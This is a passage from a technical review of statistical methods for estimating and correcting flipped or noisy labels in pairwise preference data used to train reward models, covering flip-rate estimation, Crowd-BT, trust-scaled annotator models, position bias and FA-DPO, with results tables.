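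Identifying the flipped labels was harder than estimating how many there were. Okabe and colleagues selected as many labels as the estimated rate implied, taking those with the highest flip posteriors. At injected rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, these selections contained 6.6, 3.4 and 1.9 times as many flips as a random selection would. Only 33–38% of the selected labels were flips, so deleting them all would have removed nearly two correct labels for every flipped one.

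The test is easier than the real problem in one respect. The bandwidth score always produces the same label for the same pair, so the intended labels lacked the randomness of human choices. The results show that the estimator can distinguish flips from the reward model's mistakes reasonably well, but not how well it can distinguish flips from experts' close calls.

A second test used labels computed from a property of the crystals' vibrations, again without flips. The reward model misordered 5.4% of the 6,662 held-out pairs, but the estimated flip rate was only 0.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.6–1.2%. Presumably most of the misordered pairs had small margins, for which the Bradley–Terry model already allows many contradictions. The true flip rate was zero, which the interval excludes, so the remaining 0.9% consists of reward errors that the estimator counted as flips. When Okabe and colleagues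 injected flips at rates between 5% and 30%, each additional percentage point raised the estimate by 0.85 points, with an interval of 0.54–1.16. On a larger set of crystals, each additional point raised the estimate by almost exactly one point.

### What the 5% estimate means

On the experts' 3,504 votes, the estimated flip rate was 5.0% (95% interval 0.8–9.2%). The cruder margin would have given 20.0%. Of the votes collected with the training set, 21% disagreed with the bandwidth score, so taking that score as the truth would imply that about a fifth of the votes were wrong. The same experts' apparent error rate therefore depends heavily on the reward used for comparison. An estimated flip rate is the share of labels that a particular reward model can't explain as either preferences or close calls, and it includes that model's errors.

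The estimated flip rate can also be too low. If all the experts misread the same feature of the diagrams, the reward model will learn the misreading, and the affected labels will no longer look like flips. Two errors can offset each other and produce a plausible estimate. Memorisation lowered the in-sample estimate and the cruder margin raised it, leaving it at 6.8%, close to 5%.

Okabe and colleagues argue that a 5% flip rate is too low to explain why 21% of the votes disagree with the score, and that the experts must therefore share a criterion that the score lacks. The flip rate supports only part of this argument, because some votes against the score may be close calls, which the model treats as ordinary choice randomness rather than flips. The experts' agreement with each other, discussed earlier, is better evidence of a shared criterion.

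The interval of 0.8–9.2% is too narrow because it assumes that the fitted rewards are known exactly and the comparisons are independent. The rewards would have been somewhat different with other training votes. Comparisons that share a crystal are also correlated, since an error in that crystal's reward may produce an apparent flip in any of them. The study does not estimate how much these assumptions understate the uncertainty.

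Even the reported interval, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, is wide for so many votes. At a flip rate of 5%, about 100 labels would give the same precision if we could directly observe which ones were flipped. A developer who only wants to know the flip rate may therefore learn as much from 100 good gold questions as from several thousand ordinary comparisons.

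Modelling flips also doesn't seem to have removed the need for quality control. Okabe and colleagues used the learned rewards to guide the crystal generator, then had a rater compare its crystals with those of the unguided generator without knowing which model had produced which. With a reward fitted to all 3,504 votes, the guided generator won 54.7% of the comparisons that were not ties. With a reward fitted to the 1,172 votes that passed quality control, which excluded experts who agreed too rarely with the others, it won 64.9%. The difference is a little over two standard errors, and the rater was one of the study's authors, so this evidence is only suggestive.

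### Estimating contamination without a model of flips

Okabe and colleagues take their score and their posterior from Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*. That paper addresses a more general problem, in which a fraction ε of the observations comes from an unknown source. The method, Hölder–Bayes, doesn't model this source. It multiplies the model's probabilities p by 1 − ε, so that they add up to less than one, and leaves the rest of the data unexplained. In the default version, for given model parameters, the estimate of ε is

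1 − S/C,

where S is the average of p^γ over the data and C is the average that the model itself predicts. Outliers are improbable under the model, so they lower S but not C. Hölder–Bayes doesn't rely on this single estimate, but computes a joint posterior for ε and the model's parameters.

In simulated regressions with 40% contamination, the estimates averaged 39.9% over 30 datasets. Without contamination, they still averaged 3.5% in the regressions and 6.1% in a simulation with two-dimensional Gaussian data, so a small estimate is weak evidence of any contamination. On three real regression datasets with 20% of the training outcomes shifted, the estimates were 20.6%, 20.9% and, for Californian house prices, 24.0%. The paper calls the estimate a "model-relative audit fraction" because it includes observations that the model describes badly for other reasons. Okabe and colleagues' flip rate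 has the same limitation.

Flipped comparisons don't fit this approach very well, because on a close pair the flipped label is nearly as likely as the intended one. If the rewards are exactly right, the flip rate is 10%, and γ = 1, the formula gives 9.6% when every margin is 4 but only 3.5% when every margin is 1. The flip mixture avoids this bias because it also uses the fact that a flipped label is the opposite of the intended one. This is a good reason to put an explicit flip rate inside the Hölder score, as Okabe and colleagues do.

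An earlier method, Hölder-DPO, applied the idea of a scaled model to preference data without an explicit flip rate. It is the redescending loss that Fujisawa and colleagues propose. After training, they estimate the contamination from the likelihoods σ(Δ) of the training labels. Their formula simplifies to

1 − mean(σ) · mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)),

where each mean is over the labels and γ is normally 2. (The paper prints the estimate as the smaller of zero and this expression, presumably meaning the larger. The expression is never negative anyway.)

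If correct labels have a likelihood near 1 and flipped ones a likelihood near 0, the formula gives the flip rate. But its estimate is zero only when all the likelihoods are equal, and close pairs also make them unequal. With correct rewards, no flips and a margin of 1 on every pair, the estimate is 14%. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that flipped labels have a negligible likelihood under the right model, which is plausible for easy pairs but not for close ones.

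Their controlled tests use data that suit this assumption. On film reviews, where they kept only pairs with clearly different sentiment scores, the estimates were accurate up to an injected rate of 20% and then levelled off. At an injected rate of 40%, the estimate was 24%, though it rose to 31% with γ = 4 and 44% with γ = 8. Choosing γ to get the right estimate would require already knowing the true rate. The estimates were nearly exact on a cleaned version of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which GPT-4 answers had replaced low-quality responses. There, too, one response in each pair is probably much better than the other.

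On the original Anthropic dataset, Hölder-DPO estimated a contamination of about 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the flagged comparisons and found that in many of them, both responses answered a harmful request that a language model should refuse. Annotators could easily disagree about such pairs without making a mistake, so the 25% is better understood as the share of labels that the model could not fit well than as a flip rate. Removing the flagged labels still improved the win rates of all the methods tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

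### Coin tosses in language models' own choices

Language models can also make the comparisons. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, seven open models repeatedly chose between the items in every pair from each of four 50-item sets, with the wording and order varied. The sets were jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, American cities to compare by population, and isotopes to compare by half-life. The paper estimates a random-response rate λ together with the items' scores. The prior for λ allows almost any value and has a mean of 50%, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 25%.

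These data are much better suited to estimating the flip rate than a typical reward-model dataset. Each pair has many labels, each item appears in 49 pairs, and an ordering has only 50 scores to fit. The model can't memorise individual labels, because the same two scores must account for every answer to a comparison.

The paper's main finding is that a single ordering with coin tosses often can't explain a model's choices. Under a single ordering, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices, even if it decides a constant share of comparisons by coin toss. GPT-OSS 20B violated this when asked whom the car should hit. It usually chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. Statistical tests rejected a single ordering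 for nearly all combinations of model and task.

The alternative is a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own random-response rate. In most cases, it predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, whether or not the single ordering allowed random responses. The largest gains were on half-lives and the car dilemmas. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture effectively had only one ordering, so several orderings can't explain every violation.

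In human answers to the car dilemmas, the mixture gave a weight of 59% to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women and 26% to one that sacrifices them to protect doctors and executives. A single ordering with a flip rate would hide some of this structure, because it would count many choices from the second ordering as flips.

Mistakes about facts weren't spread evenly either. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Of the triples of cities that included Denver, 13.8% violated the rule for a single ordering, compared with 5.7% of all triples. A constant random-response rate can't represent errors that concentrate on particular items. For human labels, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead assumes that the probability of a flip depends on the content of the comparison and on how the two responses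 relate.

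## A separate flip rate for each annotator

A single flip rate gives a careful annotator's label the same weight as a label from someone who clicks at random. If the dataset records who supplied each label, the developer can estimate a flip rate for each annotator and give more weight to labels from the careful ones. If an annotator is consistently wrong, their reversed labels are good evidence. However, most annotators supply only a few dozen labels, and rates estimated from so few can make the rewards worse.

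### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed Crowd-BT for ranking items from comparisons by paid crowd workers. Annotator k has a reliability η_k, which is the probability of reporting the intended label. A recorded label from this annotator has probability

η_kσ(Δ) + (1 − η_k)σ(−Δ).

This is the flip-mixture likelihood with flip rate ε_k = 1 − η_k, except that η_k can take any value from 0 to 1, so an annotator's flip rate can exceed one half.

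When the model currently gives both responses in a pair equal rewards, a label's pull on the margin is η_k − ½, where η_k is the annotator's reliability. The pull is 0.4 for a reliability of 90%, zero for 50% and −0.4 for 10%. A negative pull moves the rewards towards the response that the annotator rejected. For example, an annotator who misreads the instructions might usually mark the worse answer and have a reliability of 10%. If this annotator marks 112 as the better answer to 17 × 6, the label counts as evidence for 102, exactly as much as a label for 102 from an annotator with a reliability of 90%.

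On close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε_k)². An annotator who flips 20% or 80% of labels therefore provides 36% as much information per label as one who never flips, while an annotator who flips 45% provides 1%. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish spammers, whose random labels have no effect on the fit, from malicious or misinformed annotators, whose labels the fit reverses. Because of the mirror solution, we can't tell from the labels alone which of two opposing groups of annotators is flipping most of its labels.

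The fitting alternates between optimising the scores with the reliabilities fixed and optimising the reliabilities with the scores fixed. This basic version regularises only the scores and puts no prior on η_k. To regularise the scores, Chen and colleagues add a virtual item with a fixed score, which wins once and loses once against every real item, with both results attributed to a perfect annotator. A weight λ sets how much these virtual comparisons count. Without them, an item that won all its comparisons could get an infinite score.

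Starting values matter because the likelihood isn't concave. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η_k = 1 for everyone, which makes the first step an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If most of the annotators may be bad, they recommend starting each η_k at the annotator's share of correct answers to a few gold questions. When no expert can supply these, they suggest using pairs on which more than ten annotators have voted and at least 90% agree, although these don't protect against a mistake that most annotators share.

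The simulations compared the two starting points using 100 items and 100 annotators. Each of 400 random pairs received ten labels, and each annotator reported the true order with their own fixed probability. The table gives the percentage of all item pairs that each fit put in the right order.

| Average reliability | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all start at 1 | Crowd-BT, start from five gold pairs |
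|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| 83% | 89.0 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| 67% | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 33% | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |
| 17% | 14.4 | 12.2 | 87.8 |

At an average reliability of 50%, the ordinary fit was barely better than chance, but that was enough to start Crowd-BT in the right direction. At 33%, starting every annotator's reliability at 1 produced a good ranking in reverse order. Five gold pairs per annotator were enough to prevent this. Five answers are too few to estimate one annotator's reliability well, but 100 annotators give 500 answers, which only have to establish the direction of the ranking.

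Crowd-BT doesn't need several labels per pair, which matters for reward models. When Chen and colleagues spread 4,000 simulated labels over 4,000 pairs, it ordered 95.5% of item pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary fit. With 20 labels on each of 200 pairs, the figures were 79.3% and 74.5% (all for λ = 0.1). Even with one label per pair, the estimated reliabilities correlated at about 0.96 with the true ones. However, the simulation was favourable, since there were only 100 scores to learn and the simulated annotators were as accurate on close pairs as on easy ones.

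In the real data, 624 people compared pairs drawn from 491 texts with known reading levels and judged which text was harder. Each person could contribute at most 40 of the 12,728 labels. With λ = 1, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of text pairs correctly and the ordinary fit 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before the ordinary fit gave 66.9%. Crowd-BT was ahead at all five values of λ, though by less than in most of the simulations, perhaps because most of the annotators were good.

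### Choosing the next pair and annotator

A developer who is still collecting labels can use the estimates to choose which annotator should compare which items next. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on each score and a Beta prior on each reliability. Their simulations used a Beta(10, 1) prior, which has a mean of 91% and so assumes annotators are good until their labels suggest otherwise. After each label, they approximate the posterior with Gaussian and Beta distributions again, which makes updating fast. The mean score of the preferred item rises by its variance times (σ(−Δ) − τ), the gradient of the flip mixture's log-likelihood with respect to Δ at the annotator's current mean reliability.

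The algorithm then selects the pair and annotator with the largest expected value of

(change in the two scores) + γ × (change in the annotator's reliability).

Each change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the answer, averaged over the two possible answers. Setting γ = 1 gives the usual information gain. A larger γ means asking more about pairs whose order is already fairly certain, and these questions test the annotator much as gold questions do. In one simulation with γ = 0, accuracy rose quickly but later fell because too many pairs went to bad annotators. With γ = 30, it rose slowly at first. Chen and colleagues suggest values of about 5 to 10.

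On the reading data, random selection needed 7,250 labels to reach an accuracy of 67.1%, while active selection with γ = 5 needed 1,400. The paper's main result, 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels, is less impressive than it sounds, because that accuracy is 61.6% and guessing would give 50%. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) also addresses how to divide a limited budget between workers of different reliability and pairs of different difficulty.

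### Carelessness and poor discrimination

The main alternative to Crowd-BT is the trust-scaled model used by Hosseini and colleagues. It gives a recorded label probability σ(β_kΔ), where β_k is annotator k's reliability. Labels are random when β_k is zero and tend to be reversed when it is negative. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) uses this form for ranking, with a Gaussian as well as a logistic curve. The next table gives the probability of picking the better response for an annotator with 20% flips and one with β = 0.57.

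| Margin | 20% flips | β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 57% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 79% | 91% |
| 8 | 80% | 99% |

The flip rate represents carelessness, which flips a fifth of this annotator's labels however easy the comparison is. An annotator with a low β discriminates poorly, and so has trouble seeing small differences but almost never misses a large one. A tired expert is more like the careless annotator, while a conscientious novice is more like the one with a low β.

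Distinguishing a separate flip rate for each annotator from a separate β requires labels from the same annotator at different margins, because at any single margin some value of β reproduces any given flip rate. If we already know that an annotator picks the better response 64% of the time at a margin of 1, the two models' predictions would differ by two standard errors after about 48 labels at a margin of 4, or 18 at a margin of 8. Few annotators label that many very easy pairs, so it is more practical to fit both models to everyone's labels and see which predicts held-out labels better.

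If the developer uses the wrong model, an annotator's estimate depends on which pairs they received. The annotator with 20% flips has a fitted β of 0.57 at a margin of 1, 0.33 at a margin of 4 and 0.17 at a margin of 8. The annotator with β = 0.57 has an apparent flip rate of 20%, 8% and 1% at the same margins. Easy pairs therefore make the careless annotator look worse and the undiscriminating one look better. For the same reason, very easy gold questions detect carelessness but are a poor measure of discrimination.

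The trust-scaled model also lacks the flip mixture's protection against occasional mistakes, because when β_k is positive, a label's gradient, β_kσ(−β_kΔ), keeps growing as the rewards contradict the label more strongly. Each annotator could have both parameters, giving the likelihood ε_k + (1 − 2ε_k)σ(β_kΔ), but few annotators supply enough labels to estimate both.

### Face ages and reading difficulty

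Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare the two models on real data. They also propose a faster way to fit the trust-scaled model. It introduces an unobserved variable for each comparison that makes the log-likelihood quadratic, so that every update has a simple formula. If κ = tanh(β_kΔ/2)/(2β_kΔ) at the current estimates, the update for an annotator is

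β_k = ½ΣΔ / (ΣκΔ² + 1),

where the sums run over that annotator's labels and the 1 comes from a prior. The rewards then follow from a set of linear equations. After each round, the method rescales the rewards to a fixed spread, because the likelihood doesn't determine their scale.

In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces is older. The other is a version of the reading data with 11,763 comparisons by 624 workers. The table gives the percentage of item pairs in the right order.

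| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Trust-scaled, gradient descent | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| Trust-scaled, new method | 79.21 | 69.59 |

These results don't settle which model is better, because the trust-scaled model leads by 0.04 points on faces, Crowd-BT leads by 0.43 on reading, and neither lead is reported with a standard error. Modelling annotators gained 1.5 to 2 points on reading but only 0.2 on faces. Both datasets have about 50 comparisons per item, so the number of comparisons can't explain this difference. A likely reason is that the organisers of the face-age data had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps, and those would have been the workers with high flip rates. The trust-scaled model's clearest advantage was speed, as it took 7 seconds on the face data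 while Crowd-BT took 138.

Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the face data, until they made up 44% of the workers. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some gave inverted answers. The ordinary fit became much worse. The trust-scaled methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, a model from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019). FactorBT assumes that an annotator sometimes ignores the items and responds to irrelevant features, such as screen position. Without such features, it simply gives each annotator a separate rate of random responses. This limits flip rates to 50%, so FactorBT cannot reverse anyone's labels.

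This test does little to distinguish carelessness from poor discrimination, because both models can describe the artificial spammers. Random choosers have η = 50% in one model and β = 0 in the other, and consistent reversers have η near zero and a negative β. Spammers were also never a majority, so the ordinary fit still indicated the sign of the rewards reasonably well.

Further simulations varied the number of labels per worker. With 500 workers and fewer than eight labels each (4,000 in total), the trust-scaled method was more robust than Crowd-BT. When the same 25,000 labels were spread across more workers, up to 8,000, Crowd-BT deteriorated much faster. The labels were simulated from the trust-scaled model, which gives that method an advantage. But when no simulated workers reversed their labels, the ordinary fit did better than both models on sparse data. With only a few labels per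 worker, the errors in the estimated reliabilities outweighed the benefit of using them.

### Neural rewards

Crowd-BT and the method of Shejole and colleagues learn a separate score for each item. Hosseini and colleagues instead trained the trust-scaled model with a neural network that scores the movements of simulated robots. In most of these experiments, four simulated experts each labelled their own set of pairs, and an agent learned from the network's scores while labelling continued.

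In one manipulation task, one of the four experts systematically preferred the worse movement. The agent trained with trust values succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward and nearly 0% for one trained on an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. RIME, which filters suspicious labels without considering who supplied them, succeeded about half as often as the agent trained with trust values. When the unreliable expert answered at random instead, every method learned something and the gaps between them were smaller.

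A consistent reverser can be more useful than an annotator who guesses. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable experts, two guessers and one reverser led to an average return of 533. Replacing the reverser with a third guesser lowered it to 263. The group with the reverser did better in three of four such tests, but each test used only five runs per group, and the benefit had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

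When the trust values are trained together with a network, values that start near zero leave the reward with almost no gradient, and a consistent expert's trust can later grow without limit. Hosseini and colleagues therefore pass each value through a tanh function and divide it by the largest. They also give experts with low trust an additional, smaller weight in the reward update. In the walking task with two guessers and a reverser, returns levelled off at about 550 without this weight and reached about 950 with it.

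A model with a separate flip rate for each expert, trained on the same network, reached about 850 and fell to about 700 late in training. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that it performs worse than their full method. But for most of training it did better than the trust-scaled likelihood without the additional weight, so the result supports the weighting more than the likelihood. Both models can again describe reliable experts, guessers and reversers.

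In an offline simulation with a simpler reward, one of four experts reversed a quarter of their labels at random. This expert's trust settled at a slightly positive value, so the labels counted for less but kept their direction. This is sensible, although a flip rate of 25% would have described the expert exactly. With ten experts, as with four, the majority determined the sign of the rewards.

Similar methods exist for language models. Hosseini and colleagues cite RE-PO, which alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability and estimating whether each label is correct. It then weights the labels based on these estimates.

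### How many labels an annotator's rate needs

Suppose we know the rewards exactly and want to estimate one annotator's flip rate from n labels at a margin of Δ. If c is the probability that a label contradicts the margin, the standard error is

√(c(1 − c)/n) / tanh(Δ/2).

The table gives this standard error in percentage points for a true flip rate of 10%. The second column shows what it would be if we could observe the flips directly.

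| Labels | Flips observed | Margin 4 | Margin 2 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

In the original reading data, annotators supplied 20 labels on average, so their individual flip rates were very uncertain. Since an estimated flip rate can't be negative, many estimates will be exactly zero. With 20 labels at a margin of 1, 36% of annotators whose true flip rate is 10% would get an estimate of zero. Chen and colleagues report that about half of their annotators were estimated to be perfect, which may largely reflect the small samples. An estimate of zero also leaves the model with no protection against that annotator's mistakes.

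A good annotator can also look like a reverser by chance. Under the same assumptions, the estimated flip rate would exceed one half for 2.5% of annotators with 20 labels and 18% of those with five, and the model would then reverse their labels. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) flagged six of 346 annotators in a subset of the reading data for favouring one side of the screen, at least one of them on weak evidence. That annotator had chosen the left-hand text in all five of his or her comparisons, but an unbiased annotator would have a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the same side all five times.

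The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, and pulls harder when the annotator has few labels. In expectation–maximization, this changes the update for an annotator's flip rate to

ε_k = (m·ε̄ + Στ) / (m + n),

where ε̄ is the group average, Στ is the sum of the flip posteriors of the annotator's n labels, and m is the number of labels that the prior is worth. Suppose that the group average is 10%, m is 20, and the annotator has 20 labels on pairs so easy that every flip is obvious. With six flips, the estimate is 20% instead of 30%, and with no flips it is 5% instead of zero. An m of 20 is appropriate if the true rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. It should be larger if annotators are more alike. When all of an annotator's pairs are too close to be informative, every τ equals ε_k and the estimate settles at the group average,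 as it should.

Shrinkage towards a single average works badly for reversers. An annotator who reverses all 20 labels gets an estimated flip rate of 55%, so the model gives almost no weight to labels that it could have reversed. A prior with a small second peak near 100% would handle such annotators better.

The prior that Shejole and colleagues use is centred on β = 0, so it assumes that an unknown annotator answers at random. By a rough calculation, it shrinks the estimate of an annotator's β by about 10% with 20 labels and 30% with five. This is reasonable on a platform full of spammers, but elsewhere it gives good labels too little weight. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also uses a Bayesian model of rater quality, with closed-form updates. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) pools each clinician's answers across questions to avoid overfitting the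 comparisons on any one question. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) stabilises Crowd-BT's reliability estimates with virtual comparisons like those in the original Crowd-BT paper.

A developer can't fit separate flip rates if the dataset omits annotator identities. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, for example, contains only the chosen and rejected conversations. A pseudonymous number for each annotator would be enough. Without one, a single flip rate still models each label correctly, provided that pairs were assigned to annotators at random. The flip-mixture likelihood is linear in the flip rate, so averaging it over annotators gives the same formula with the average rate. However, the developer loses precision. If half of the labels come from annotators who never flip labels and half from annotators who flip 40% of them,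 the average rate is 20%, and knowing who supplied each label would increase the information from close pairs by 44%.

The trust-scaled model doesn't have this property, because an average of logistic curves with different scales is not a logistic curve. A single scale fitted to unidentified annotators is therefore wrong at some margins. It tends to underestimate how often annotators agree on close pairs or overestimate how often they agree on easy ones.

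### Language models as annotators

Sparsity is much less of a problem when language models act as judges, because the developer knows which model supplied each label and can collect thousands of labels from each. Recent work on such judges mostly favours the trust-scaled form. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that flips suit random or adversarial workers, whereas language models are rarely adversarial and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences in quality. This argument is plausible for reversers but weaker for careless judges, because a judge can lose track of which answer came first even when one is far better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* includes a random-response rate for language models.

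Language models can also report a probability instead of a verdict. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses these probabilities in BT-σ, a Bradley–Terry model that gives each judge its own discrimination parameter. One version gives each judge a separate parameter for each aspect of quality, since a good judge of fluency may be a poor judge of accuracy. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), the work on BT-σ shows that ignoring differences between judges can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow around biased estimates.

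*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the log-odds of judge j's preference on item i, under the original conditions, as

a_j·q_i + b_j + noise.

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference, a_j is the judge's discrimination, and b_j is its tendency to favour the candidate labelled A. The amount of noise also differs between judges. A judge that overstates its confidence will have a large a_j whether or not it is accurate, so a_j means little without the judge's noise level. The model requires every a_j to be positive, which rules out the mirror solution but also prevents the model from reversing a judge.

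More labels don't help with errors that the judges share. If most of the panel prefers longer answers, that preference becomes part of q_i, and a judge that ignores length will appear less discriminating than the others.

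## Flip rates that change with the comparison

An annotator may make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, for example by clicking on the left-hand response when distracted or by losing track of two long answers. The flip mixture can allow for this by giving each comparison its own value of ε, but then labels alone can't show whether a comparison was hard or its annotators were careless. Separating the two depends on which features of the comparison are allowed to influence ε.

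### The side of the screen

Put the two responses in a fixed order, such as left and right, and let p = σ(Δ) be the probability that the annotator intends to choose the left one. Let ε₀ be the probability that an intended choice of the right response becomes a label for the left, and ε₁ the probability of the opposite error. The probability of a label for the left response is then

q = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)p,

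which is Hausman and colleagues' formula applied to comparisons. A preference for one side of the screen appears as unequal rates. Suppose an annotator doesn't read the responses in 20% of comparisons and then picks the left one three times out of four. This gives q = 0.15 + 0.8p, so ε₀ is 15% and ε₁ is 5%. If the annotator always picks the left response when not reading, ε₀ is 20% and ε₁ is zero.

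If the developer shows the responses in random order, each one appears on the left half the time. Averaged over both positions, the probability of a label for a given response is

(ε₀ + ε₁)/2 + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)p,

where p is now the probability of intending that response. This is the ordinary flip mixture with the average of the two rates, which is 10% for both annotators above.

If the order of the answers isn't randomized, a preference for one side biases the fitted rewards. Suppose a new model's answers always appear on the left and are exactly as good as the old model's. An annotator who clicks left without reading in 20% of comparisons will choose the new model's answers 60% of the time, and an ordinary fit will give them a margin of 0.41 instead of zero. Assuming a symmetric flip rate of 10% raises the margin to 0.51.

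Recording the positions is worthwhile even when the order is random, because a label for the right-hand response can't be a slip for this annotator. If the developer knows both rates, using the positions adds only 4% to the information from near ties but nearly quadruples the information from pairs with a margin of 4.

Position can also affect the judgment itself by shifting the margin, so that the probability of a label for the left response is σ(Δ + c), where c is the advantage of being on the left. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses this form, with the same shift for every feature on which it compares items. Bradley–Terry models with order effects go back at least to the 1970s, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). A shift of 0.41 also makes the left response win 60%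 of ties. But if the right response is better by 4, it wins 97% of the time with the shift and only 79% with the unequal flip rates. The shift fits an annotator who reads both responses and lets position decide close calls, whereas unequal flip rates fit one who sometimes doesn't read the responses.

### FactorBT

FactorBT, the model from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, extends the second idea to any feature that shouldn't matter. The probability that annotator k chooses the first item is

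(1 − λ_k)σ(Δ) + λ_kσ(r_k · x),

where λ_k is the share of answers that ignore the items' quality, x lists the irrelevant features, and r_k describes how annotator k reacts to them. If screen position is the only feature, this is the two-rate model, with ε₀ = λ_kσ(r_k) and ε₁ = λ_kσ(−r_k).

One test added simulated annotators, who always called the first text harder, to the reading-difficulty data. FactorBT's accuracy remained stable even when there were as many simulated annotators as real ones, while the accuracy of the other methods fell. FactorBT was also the most accurate method without the simulated annotators, which suggests that some of the real annotators favoured one side.

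A test with search results was less clear. Annotators compared Yandex's results for a query with Google's results for an altered version, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so the Yandex page should have won. Half of the added spammers always chose the left page and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both identified the better system, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, a difference the paper leaves for further study. Crowd-BT probably looked more stable because the spammers who favoured Yandex were always right in this dataset, so treating them as reliable helped. When the better results always have the same page design, we can't tell from the labels whether annotators preferred the design or the results. Showing the pages in random order avoids this problem for position bias.

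### A flip rate predicted from the responses

The harm from flips also depends on which comparisons they affect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset after reversing 30% of the labels. In an 86-million-parameter model, reversing the pairs with the smallest margins changed the preferred response in 40% of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins changed it in 23%, and reversing random pairs in 20%. In the earlier single-weight example, most of the harm came from flips on easy pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, so no correct labels remained there to outweigh the flipped ones. A network may also be able to learn a reversed preference for one group of pairs without changing its other predictions much.

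*When Human Preferences Flip* tries to learn where flips occur. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the flip-mixture likelihood with a separate rate for each comparison,

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω · h),

where h is a list of features and the weights ω are learned. There are three pairs of features:

- the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths;
- the average log-probability of the two responses under the language model, and the difference;
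- the average implicit reward of the two responses, and the difference.

All the differences are absolute values, so the features don't change if the responses swap places. The flip rate therefore can't depend on which response the label favours. Length is included because long responses take more effort to compare, and the log-probabilities are meant to capture how hard the text is to understand.

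Training starts with ordinary DPO as a warm-up, then alternates between updating ω with the language model fixed and updating the language model with ω fixed. The update for ω is proportional to (τ − ε)h, where τ is the flip posterior. This is logistic regression with τ as the target, so the method learns which features predict that a label will contradict the current rewards. The paper describes this step as convex, but it is guaranteed to be convex only if the rewards determine the intended label with certainty. Otherwise τ changes with ω, and the loss can have the same concave regions as the flip mixture.

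As in Crowd-BT, ε can exceed one half, which reverses the label's pull on the rewards.

### What the experiments with FA-DPO show

The main experiments used Pythia-1B and two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dataset in which the chosen response is usually much better than the rejected one. The experiments simulated flips by scoring each comparison's features with a randomly initialised logistic model and reversing every label with a score above 0.8. Adjusting this model changed the share of labels flipped. In runs with injected flips, FA-DPO received only the length features, so that its flip model would be incomplete. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that each method ordered correctly.

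| Injected flips | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, rDPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, rDPO | HH_Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 99.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 98.8 |

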